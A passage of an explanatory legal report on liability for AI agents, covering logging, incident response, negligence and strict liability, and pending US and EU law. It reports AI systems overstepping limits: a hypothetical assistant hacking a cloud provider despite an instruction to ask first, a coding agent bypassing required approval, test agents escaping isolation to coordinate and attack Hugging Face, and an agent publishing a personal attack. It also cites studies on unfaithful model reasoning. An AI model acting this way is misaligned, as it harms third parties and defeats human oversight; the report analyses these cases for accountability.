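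Certification could eventually affect agents' access to users' accounts as well as insurance. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to study who should decide whether an agent may operate a user's account. If the platform decides, it can shut out useful agents after users and providers have invested in them, but leaving the decision to the user gives the agent's provider too little reason to prevent harm to others. Zhang and Xu propose that platforms be required to admit agents certified for things such as security, auditability and the user's power to revoke access. Their simulations illustrate the model but do not estimate the effects of a real scheme.

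A company that applies for insurance also has to describe its safeguards accurately. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and that this came to light after a ransomware attack. The company agreed to the cancellation. A deployer could lose its cover in the same way if it tells its insurer that clerks review every payment and its logs show that they don't.

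## Keeping records and acting when an agent goes wrong

A company sued over its agent has to show what it decided about the agent and why, often years later. By then, the people who chose the agent may have left and the provider may have retired the model, so the company needs records from when it made those decisions.

### What to keep

For the invented invoice agent, the most important record is of the decision to rely on it. This record includes the reliance conditions, the trial results, the alternatives the company considered and the name of the person who approved the decision. A dated trial of 2,000 invoices is much better evidence than an explanation written after a supplier sues. The company also needs a history of the agent's models, instructions, permissions and payment caps, including who changed each one and when. Otherwise it may not know which version it tested.

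The company should also record near misses, such as a duplicate payment that a clerk cancelled during the two-day hold. A single near miss means little, but ten in a month involving the same supplier are a warning. The record should include what the company changed in response, because failing to act on a warning is evidence of carelessness.

### What an action log has to show

Engineers usually design logs to help them fix software, so even an enormous log can lack the information a lawyer needs. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) gives the example of a company that logs who approved an action but not how long they took, so it can't prove that they considered the action before approving it.

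Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a log can establish a legal fact only if it identifies the legally relevant events and how they relate. Suppose one agent reads confidential merger documents and another sends messages to a trading desk. Company policy permits both actions. A log that only lists these actions cannot show whether confidential information passed from one agent to the other. It also cannot show whether an agent's authority was still valid when it acted, or whether a person had the power and time to intervene. Janssen plans to test the argument on expert panels but has not reported results.

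An entry for the invoice agent that meets these requirements might look like this.

| Field | Invented log entry |
|---|---|
| Time and requester | 9 June, 10:42, run started by an accounts clerk under her own login |
| Versions | Model 5.1, instructions 12, payment rules 7 |
| Authority | Pay matched invoices up to $10,000. Granted by the finance director on 1 June, expires 30 June, not revoked |
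| Records used | Invoice 4471, purchase order 2208, delivery record 3150 |
| Action | Pay $8,400 to the account on the supplier file |
| Rule check | Permitted by rule 3 |
| Human review | Clerk opened the purchase order and approved after six minutes. She could cancel until 11 June, 10:42 |
| Result | Bank released the payment on 11 June |

The entry lists the records by number so that others can check them. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, studied logs from simulated banking agents that cited their sources with labels such as "in-3". Nobody can verify such a citation without a table linking each label to a record. When the researchers asked an AI model, Sonnet, to reconstruct what had happened without this table, it named a source in 26 of the 28 cases that depended on the table. It guessed correctly in 22 of them. A company that uses AI to summarise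 its logs for a court should therefore check that the logs support each finding.

The log should also be hard to alter. Yao would require tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. Protecting the record doesn't show that the action was proper, however. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a record can carry an agent's valid signature and still show a breach of policy.

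### Responding to a failure

Suppose an update on Monday makes the invoice agent misread a layout that a tenth of its invoices use, and a clerk notices at the end of Wednesday. The agent has been misdirecting nine or ten payments a day, worth about $11,400. A sensible response would go roughly in this order.

1. Stop the agent and whatever it has set in motion. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can schedule tasks and start subagents. Ending one conversation may leave those running. Whoever is on duty needs permission to stop the agent without calling a meeting.
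2. Withdraw its credentials, including any that its tools hold. Someone should first note what each key could do, because this may be hard to establish once the key is gone.
3. Preserve the evidence before anyone repairs or reinstalls the software. On OpenClaw, Gruber and Hilgert found the richest evidence in the session transcripts, and older copies of the settings file also survived. Other logs sat in a temporary folder, which a restart may erase. The company should also suspend automatic deletion and ask the vendor to keep its own logs.
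4. Reverse what it can. Tuesday's and Wednesday's payments are still on hold, so the company can cancel about 19 wrong ones, worth roughly $23,000. It has to ask for Monday's money back. If the bank is about to release a payment, cancelling it comes before copying files.
5. Notify the bank, the affected suppliers, the vendor and the insurer. If the agent exposed personal data, the law may also set a deadline for telling a regulator.
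6. Investigate every payment since the update, including those that nobody has complained about.
7. Decide whether to resume. The finance director, who accepted the original reliance conditions, should make this decision in writing.

Contracts can make the fourth step easier. IMDA suggests that a company whose staff review an agent's purchases once a week could negotiate a right to cancel them within a week. PocketOS's experience shows that backups matter too.

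Investigators cannot rely on replaying the incident to reproduce the error. Gruber and Hilgert warn that the same input may not produce the same trace, because the model, its context and the surrounding software all affect what the agent does. If the invoice agent misreads a particular invoice one time in ten, a single rerun has a 90% chance of missing the error. The company would need 29 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

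### When to reopen the decision

The invented company's conditions for relying on the agent already lapse when its model, instructions or tools change, because the trial results no longer apply to the software in use. A new tool, such as the power to edit the supplier file, also changes how much harm a mistake can cause. A new kind of task can have both effects, since an agent that pays invoices well may handle credit notes badly.

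The objection is that providers change their models too often for this to be practical. Having clerks process a month's invoices during each new trial would cost about $12,000. If a new model arrived every two months, the agent would be on trial half the time. A company might then skip the trials, or put off updates that fix security faults.

A quicker method is to run the new version on 2,000 saved invoices for which the company already knows the correct payments, using a dummy bank account. The company should also repeat the tests with forged invoices and payment time-outs. Saved invoices cannot include layouts that suppliers have introduced since, so clerks could review every payment in the first live week, for about $1,400. The company would then need the full trial only if the new version did worse, or if the agent had gained a new power or a new kind of work.

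EU product law makes a similar distinction. Under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a modification is generally "substantial" if it changes a product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Other product safety rules may set their own threshold. According to the Directive's recitals, a software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification (European Union, 2024). The law then treats the product as newly put into service on the date of the change. The Directive does not specify when deployers should repeat a trial, but its test is a useful guide to which changes need the most scrutiny.

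### The agent's written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but it may not accurately explain why they acted. In IMDA's example of an assistant that hacks into a cloud provider, the assistant's user, Alice, had told it to ask before taking any high-impact action. The assistant wrote that the hack was a high-impact action, but that Alice was asleep and the class she wanted might soon be full. If that account is accurate, clearer instructions from Alice would probably have made no difference, which would help her dispute causation. But IMDA's group was unsure whether a court could accept it as accurate.

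*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) supports that doubt. Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions and planted hints that pointed to particular answers. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only about 28.6% of their answers. A company that keeps an agent's final explanation but not its reasoning may therefore be discarding the more informative record.

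*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) found a closer link between reasoning and action. Its agents had to move files without touching locked ones, while a background process reported that it had switched a file's lock but not whether the file was now locked. One model broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts when it acted directly, and in at most 2.3% when it reasoned first. When the agents were then given reasoning written for a history in which one lock had a different setting, they acted on it even when it contradicted their own history.

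These results are compatible. According to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but keeping track of changing locks is harder. By the same logic, the invoice agent's reasoning deserves more weight when the agent has reconciled three part deliveries with a credit note than when it has matched one invoice to one order. However, Mouseli and Moayedi tested only small models on one simple task, and the UK AI Security Institute has warned that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

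A court could reasonably treat an agent's written reasoning as a lead that other evidence has to confirm. The reasoning is fairly good evidence of what information had reached the agent. If the agent wrote that a supplier's bank details had changed, the company will struggle to argue that its systems gave no sign of the change. A statement that the agent checked the purchase order is weak evidence unless the log shows that it opened the file. Stated reasons for an action are weaker still, but experts can test them. If the agent wrote that it paid because the invoice was marked "urgent", an expert can give the agent the same invoice many times, with and without that word, and compare the results.

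### When records prove fault

Good records can also help the other side win a lawsuit. K&L Gates' *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* (2026) advises that relevant prompts, outputs and activity logs are subject to discovery, the process by which parties to an American lawsuit obtain each other's evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO’s Bot Debacle* (2026) describes a Delaware case in which a chief executive had consulted ChatGPT about taking control of a subsidiary. The court treated his chatbot sessions as evidence that the company's stated reasons for dismissing the subsidiary's key executives were a pretext. If the invented company noted that its invoice agent misreads a certain layout and then did nothing for two months, that note could similarly damage its case.

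This gives companies a reason to write less down, but a company can be liable for a danger it should have known about, even if it didn't. Without records, it would also struggle to prove that it ran a trial, set caps and reviewed payments. In American federal courts, claimants generally cannot use safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, so companies have one less reason to avoid recording them. The rule does not exclude evidence of what the company knew before the injury.

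Missing records can count against a defendant too. Yao argues that if logs are missing, selective or self-serving, courts could draw an adverse inference against whoever controlled the logging, or make that party disprove the claim. In American federal courts, however, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. The rule also covers only records that the party should have preserved, so it does not apply to logs that nobody created.

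### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The Product Liability Directive does not require claimants to prove carelessness. It applies to products, including software, that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

Suppose a family buys an agent to remove duplicate photos, and the family's whole photo archive disappears. The family must first present enough evidence to make its claim plausible, for instance that the photos vanished while the agent was running. The manufacturer must then disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets and require that the evidence be presented clearly. According to the recitals, the manufacturer may also have to create new documents by compiling the evidence it has.

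The family still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | The product was defective |
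| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A claimant who relies on excessive difficulty has to argue that the difficulty exists but doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

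The consequences for a manufacturer that kept no logs are less clear. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal, so a company with nothing to hand over may not have breached it. The recitals partly fill this gap by treating the absence of legally required logging as grounds for presuming a defect. But ComplexDiscovery reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Until then, a claimant may have to rely on obvious malfunction or excessive difficulty of proof. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, adds that nobody yet knows whether courts will presume a defect after a merely technical failure to disclose.

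The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months. Under the Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but no later than ten years after the product reached the market. A manufacturer that deletes its logs after six months could lose the evidence it needs to rebut a presumption.

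The Directive would not help a supplier whom the invoice agent failed to pay. It compensates people, not companies, and only for death or injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and loss of data that is not used for work. The EU considered an AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof in claims based on fault, but withdrew the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law. For now, someone in the EU who sues a deployer for carelessness has to rely mainly on national rules of evidence.

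## How a court would judge the delegation

Good records show a court what a company did about its agent, but the court must still judge whether that was enough, with few past cases to guide it. IMDA's working group therefore tested the existing rules on a hypothetical case in which an AI personal assistant breaks into a cloud provider's servers to book its user a place in a class.

### Alice's assistant

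Alice uses an assistant, sold by Company Y, that can operate a web browser as a person would. She lets it open a document containing her phone number and credit card details, with a limit on what it may spend. A cloud provider, Z, stores the document. With every new task, Alice tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, such as making a purchase.

One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, so the assistant cannot open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get the data, despite Z's industry-standard security. The hack causes more downtime, which costs Z money, and makes other people's documents public. Some of those people then lose money to identity theft. They and Z want compensation.

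The group generally agreed that carelessness by any company in the chain could foreseeably harm Z and the others. It was less sure that Company Y's relationship with Z was close enough to create a duty. One argument for a duty is that companies sell agents for use at scale, and people already expect those companies to patch security flaws after the sale. Some members added that whoever controls how an agent works ought to have its potential victims in mind. An American court might find a duty more easily but could still reject Z's claim because the loss was purely financial.

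To decide who had breached a duty, the group started from what each party controlled.

| Party | What it might reasonably have done |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, add guardrails against illegal or harmful acts, and disclose known weaknesses, such as how often the model asks for confirmation |
| Tool provider | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful, although its browser tool worked as intended |
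| Company Y | Test whether the assistant follows instructions and avoids illegal or unsafe acts, add safeguards if it does not, give users ways to supervise it, and disclose the remaining risks |
| Alice | Tell the assistant when to ask permission, as she did, and perhaps monitor it |
| Z | Keep its systems secure, and perhaps take measures against agents in particular, such as CAPTCHA tests |

Company Y's position would depend heavily on its tests. If Y never tested what the assistant does when it meets an obstacle, it left out an obvious test for software meant to run unattended. If Y did test this and saw the assistant work around obstacles, it had a reason to add a limit that the model could not override. Y's warning to Alice that the assistant might act unexpectedly did nothing to protect Z.

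Because Y sold the assistant to the general public, the group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". Finer grades of expertise seemed unwieldy, though a court could still expect more of an expert, as it does of executive directors compared with non-executive ones. It was less clear whether a reasonable user would monitor the assistant. An assistant that can do almost anything online might go wrong at any moment, so Alice would have to watch it constantly, even at midnight. Few people would buy an assistant that needed such monitoring, and a court should hesitate to require it.

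The hypothetical company with the invoice agent could not expect the same leniency. It can run a trial of the agent, have its bank enforce payment caps and pay clerks to review the work, none of which Alice can easily do. The group also suggested that deployers could match the level of oversight to the risk. The company would be doing this if its clerks approved the 100 largest invoices and checked a sample of the rest.

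If Z had left a known security hole open, a court could reduce Z's compensation for contributory negligence, and the people whose documents leaked might have a claim against Z. The group was unsure whether businesses must now guard specifically against agents, and its answer might change as agents become more common.

Causation would be the most expensive part of the case to prove. An expert can look for a mistake in ordinary code if the developer hands it over. With a trained model, the expert also has to assess whether the training data was adequate, and no one can say how many examples a model needs for a given task.

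However, a claimant may not need to pinpoint what went wrong inside the model. Suppose Z argues that Y should have built software that blocks any attempt to enter a site except through its normal login page. If that block would have stopped the hack, it doesn't matter why the model attempted it. It can therefore be easier to show fault in the arrangements around an agent than in the model, so claimants may focus on limits and oversight.

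### What someone had to foresee

Even if Z proves carelessness and causation, the type of harm must have been foreseeable, though the way it happened need not have been. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A lamp fell in, and an explosion badly burned an eight-year-old boy. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

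*The Wagon Mound* (1961) limits liability to the kind of harm a reasonable person could have foreseen. A ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, the oil caught fire, and a wharf burned. The Privy Council rejected the wharf owner's claim for the fire damage because, on the evidence, a reasonable person would not have known that furnace oil could burn on water.

Alice's case could go either way, because the precedents do not settle how broadly a court should describe the type of harm. If the type is "financial loss", anyone who gives an assistant a credit card can foresee it. But if it is "loss from an attack on a stranger's computers", the hack was arguably an abnormal and disproportionate step for software that runs daily errands. IMDA's group acknowledged that the line between the type of harm and its method can be fine.

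To avoid the problem, some members argued that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen that something unforeseen will happen and has accepted the risk. Taken literally, this argument goes too far, because no harm would ever be too remote for liability and negligence would lose one of its main limits.

A narrower version of the argument is more convincing, because some kinds of misbehaviour are now well documented. One member described a coding agent that needed the head of engineering's approval before it released a fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way to release it without approval. Alice's assistant behaved similarly, with worse results.

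Two months after IMDA published its paper, a swarm of agents hacked part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Five days later OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. In August OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" (Chesterman, 2026, *They can book trips and manage work projects*).

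These agents were taking part in tests of their hacking ability, so the incident does not show that an assistant would hack a server to book a class. But courts judge foresight as of the time of the breach. A company that released an assistant in May 2026 could plausibly argue that nobody expected it to attack a stranger's servers. That argument would be much harder to make for the same assistant released in October. Alice might still be able to make it, since a reasonable non-technical user may not follow security news.

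The invented company could hardly argue that ordinary errors were unforeseeable, because its own trial measured the rate of wrong payments. It could argue that the harm was too remote only if the agent did something quite different, such as using a password it had found to enter a supplier's system and delete records. Even that would be hard to call unforeseeable after the PocketOS deletion.

### What courts and legislatures have settled

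*Moffatt v. Air Canada* comes closest to a ruling on care. Jake Moffatt, a customer, had relied on a statement by the airline's chatbot that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the statement as negligent misrepresentation. It held that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and it awarded him C$650.88 in damages.

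The tribunal did not say how much testing or supervision would have been enough. Air Canada gave it no information about how the chatbot worked, so it had little to assess. The tribunal hears small claims, and its decisions do not bind courts. The chatbot only gave advice, and Moffatt bought the ticket himself.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) concerned trades made by software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its system off from outside price data. As a result, a trading program belonging to B2C2 sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades, arguing that they were a mistake and that B2C2 knew it.

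The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal let the trades stand. Because no person had made them, the majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and he had not known of any mistake. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have recognised a gross error.

Suppose the invented company's agent orders $20 worth of paper for $5,000, and the seller's software accepts. To cancel the order under the majority's approach, the company would have to show that whoever programmed the seller's software knew of such mistakes. Canceling would be much easier under the dissenting judge's approach.

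IMDA's group considered it an open question whether *Quoine* applies to AI agents. B2C2's program followed fixed rules, so its programmer's expectations were a reasonable guide to its behaviour. An agent built on a language model may make choices that no programmer considered, and a company could try to use this to escape responsibility. The dissenting approach avoids this difficulty but makes it harder to know which deals will stand. Under either approach, *Quoine* is about whether a contract binds, and a company can be bound by a bad deal however carefully it supervised the software.

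California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out the defence that the AI acted autonomously. Yao sees the law as a shift away from the idea that an AI's autonomous act breaks the chain of human responsibility. The statute does not specify what a careful company would have done, and the invented company could still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame someone else's carelessness.

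The prominent American rulings of 2026 on AI tools have not set a standard of care for delegating to an AI agent. The Ninth Circuit decided the case about Perplexity's shopping tool under hacking laws, and the claims against Workday rest on discrimination law. A judge deciding whether the invoice company was careless would have to reason from cases about barges, trustees and employees.

### Ordinary negligence, with repairs

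Existing law may be good enough to judge these cases. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, objects to "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology must need new law. He argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that tort law has already solved similar problems. For example, courts often cannot be sure whether better treatment would have saved a patient, and medical malpractice law has ways of handling that uncertainty. Most of IMDA's group also thought the common law could deal with many cases involving agents.

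Herbosch finds AI more troublesome where systems are very complex or opaque, or where much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for the system. He also distinguishes a driver who chooses an autonomous car, and so has some control over the risk, from a patient who has no control because the hospital uses AI without the patient's knowledge. In this respect, Alice is like the driver and Z is like the patient.

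One of his proposed refinements would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law holds a manufacturer liable for that kind of defect, such as a badly welded bicycle frame, even if the manufacturer took every possible care. A developer could then be strictly liable for inadequate training data, although a court would first have to decide what counts as inadequate, which IMDA's group found very difficult.

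### Judging an agent by its design

Yao thinks courts need a more specific test and proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for developers. It has four requirements.

| Requirement | What it would mean for the invented invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Confirmation before high-risk actions | The agent describes a large or irreversible payment and waits for approval |
| Openness about uncertainty | It shows which records support a payment and which details it could not match |
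| Regular checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal | It needs fresh permission when it starts a new kind of task |
| Tamper-evident logs | The company can show who approved what, and when |

The standard is attractive because a judge can check whether these features exist without understanding machine learning. It also helps to divide the blame. Yao likens a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent to someone who hires an independent contractor. Such a person is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. In the Davos case, Heyneman's request for a speaking slot or some meetings did not authorise a five-figure sponsorship. If the system had no spending cap and no confirmation step, the fault may lie with the company that built or deployed it. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments.

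Another of Yao's cases is less favorable to the person who delegates. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after his project rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, contribute fixes and blog about its work, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao would judge the operator by how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs. A user who makes an informed choice to let an agent run without approvals can bear more of the fault, but that choice does not excuse a developer whose system publishes false accusations without any check.

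The main weakness of Yao's standard is that a safety feature can exist and still fail. Alice told her assistant to ask first, but it hacked Z while she slept, so a confirmation step protects Z only if software outside the model enforces it. Even then, the person confirming may not be paying attention, as when Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Courts applying the standard would need evidence of how often a safeguard works. Otherwise, developers could meet the standard with prompts that users approve without reading.

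### Strict liability

Under strict liability, Z would not have to prove that anyone was careless. IMDA's group sketched a version in which the model developer, the system provider and the deployer are all liable, and the victim can claim from any of them. The three would then argue over how much each should pay. Since that could take years, the law could instead name one of them to pay first, such as the one with the most money.

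*Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) offers a possible model. Water from a landowner's reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, and the landowner had to pay even though he had not been careless. Some members compared an agent that escapes its user's control to the water. Others doubted that an agent that mostly books restaurants is dangerous in the relevant sense.

The EU's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, is a narrower form of strict liability. Even if it applied in Singapore, it would probably help no one in Alice's case, because Z is a company and the victims of identity theft lost only money.

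Suppose the losses caused by the hypothetical invoice agent fell on outsiders. Under Learned Hand's formula, the company would have to review the 100 largest invoices for $1,500 a month, which leaves an expected loss of $5,280. In negligence, the outsiders would bear that loss. Strict liability would shift it to the company, which would still choose the same review because checking every invoice costs more than it saves.

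However, strict liability would affect whether the company uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent does work the company would otherwise drop, and the work earns $6,000 a month before the cost of review.

In negligence: the company gains $6,000 − $1,500 = $4,500, and outsiders lose $5,280

Under strict liability: the company makes $6,000 − $1,500 − $5,280 = −$780

The work does more harm than good in both cases, but only strict liability gives the company a financial reason to stop. A court could reach the same result in negligence by holding that using an agent for this work was careless. IMDA's group accepted that a deployer's choice of task could be a breach, but a claimant would need good figures to prove the breach.

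Some members objected that strict liability treats companies that invest in testing and guardrails the same as those that don't. The rule would treat them alike, but a well-tested agent should cause fewer losses, so the careful company would pay less. Another objection, that users will become careless if someone else always pays, is stronger. A court could address it by reducing a careless user's compensation, but that wouldn't help a stranger harmed by the user's agent.

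The most serious worry is that an agent's mistake may spread much further than the harm from a defective kettle, reaching people the provider has never heard of. Companies might then abandon useful products because they cannot estimate or insure the risk. The group discussed compromises, including strict liability only for high-risk uses, a cap on damages, liability only to victims one or two steps removed from the agent, and a rule that covers only sales to consumers. It also discussed keeping negligence but shifting the burden of proof. This last option seems the most promising for ordinary business uses such as paying invoices, because the deployer holds most of the evidence about the limits and checks it used.

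### When everyone took care

IMDA's group accepted that the hack could have happened even if everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. Hawthorne raises the same problem for agents generally in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*. If care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, companies and users have to ask whether negligence is an adequate framework.

The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because reasonable care can include not using an agent or giving it less access. If no safeguard could reliably keep Alice's assistant from hacking, a court could ask why Y gave it unrestricted access to the internet. But if the assistant is useful to millions of people and very rarely causes harm, it may be reasonable to sell it despite the risk. Under negligence law, Z would then bear a loss from a product it neither chose nor profited from.

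That seems unfair to Z, and moving the loss to Y also makes practical sense. Suppose a hack like this happens once a year among a million users and costs its victims $2 million. Y could cover the cost by charging each user an extra $2 a year, but a single victim could go out of business. Desai argues more generally in *‘Strict liability’* that strict liability would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit from AI.

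The case for leaving the loss with Z is that large cloud providers can insure against hacking, whoever the hacker is, and know better than Y what an outage would cost them. Victims of identity theft don't have these advantages. IMDA's group did not choose between these views, but suggested considering who benefits from the agent, what the companies disclosed, who has insurance and whether it was reasonable to rely on the system. Whether a deployer's reliance was reasonable depends largely on whether it had sound conditions for relying on the system and kept to them.

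### Lawsuits instead of rules in the United States

The Trump administration is counting on liability to make AI companies careful. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". On 29 September, AI executives signed a White House commitment to certain safety values, which Trump called "morally binding" (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, Roll Call, 2026).

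Lawsuits can make companies take care only if plaintiffs have a reasonable chance of winning. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

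Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil claims when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. He said that AI companies could be held accountable under state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, because the common law adapts well to new situations. He still urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable.

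The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, had announced his own bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, the day before. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced it. The bill would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents. Hawley said it covers reckless design and reckless deployment. But 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, describes a test for developers that is closer to negligence. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable only if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage.

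U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that the bill would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It would cover defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a provision that would let a court infer a design defect from the kind of accident that happened, without proof of a specific fault. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would instead require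 developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm.

If these proposals applied to Alice's case, they would probably lead to different results.

| Proposal | Who might have to compensate Z |
|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | The developer, if its safeguards against hacking were unreasonable and it should have known the agent could hack. Probably not Alice, who did not know |
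| CLAIM Act | The developer, even if it was careful |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, if the design was defective or the warnings inadequate |
| Trump America AI Act | The developer or a deployer, but only if the harm was foreseeable |

Most of these bills are aimed at developers, so they would do little to clarify how carefully a company must supervise an invoice agent. But under the AI LEAD Act, if a developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts, the deployer may be as liable as the developer would have been (Senate Judiciary Committee). A company that bought a cheap agent from a foreign start-up could then be liable for a design it had no part in, so it would have a strong reason to investigate the start-up's finances before buying.

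Congress could also remove some of the existing law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the bill could override AB 316, in which case Californian defendants could again blame the agent.

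## When lawyers and doctors delegate to AI

Courts have decided few cases about companies that delegate to AI agents, but many about lawyers who cited cases that an AI model had made up. Most of these lawyers used chatbots or research tools, not agents. The courts judged them mainly on what they filed, which counts against the claim that care now depends on well-chosen arrangements for delegation and oversight. Evidence from medicine supports the claim more strongly, because a large trial has shown that one radiologist using AI can replace two on most breast scans.

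### The lawyer who files

The leading English ruling is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent cases in a claim about housing for a homeless man. One had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. In the second, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim against a bank relied on research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

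The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search. The court called the solicitor's failure to check "lamentable" but accepted that he had not known the citations were false.

Nobody established that the barrister had used AI. She denied it, then said she might have read AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The source of the false cases made little difference, because she had put them before a court and could not explain where they came from. She had to pay £2,000 in costs, and the court referred her to her regulator.

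Paying for a specialist tool doesn't remove the duty either. In April 2026, American courts fined lawyers $2,500 in each of two cases where the false citations came from LexisNexis products, according to legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of AI hallucination cases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools, though newer tools are probably better.

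Careful prompting does not replace checking the output. An English tax tribunal suggested reducing the risk through steps such as telling the tool not to answer if it is unsure, but the High Court later doubted that this would make a material difference.

Learned Hand's formula supports a strict rule that lawyers check every citation. If a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spends three minutes on each of a brief's 20 citations, the check costs $300. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer who had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. If a false citation causes a loss of that size, the check is worth making as long as it prevents at least one such loss in every 130 briefs.

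The lawyer's own fine is usually much smaller. Langham (2026) counted 58 cases with monetary sanctions in the first part of 2026. The sanction was between $1,000 and $5,000 in 26 of them and exceeded $50,000 in two. Another 21 matters led to disciplinary referrals, which can threaten a lawyer's licence and probably deter carelessness more than the fines do.

### How common the cases are

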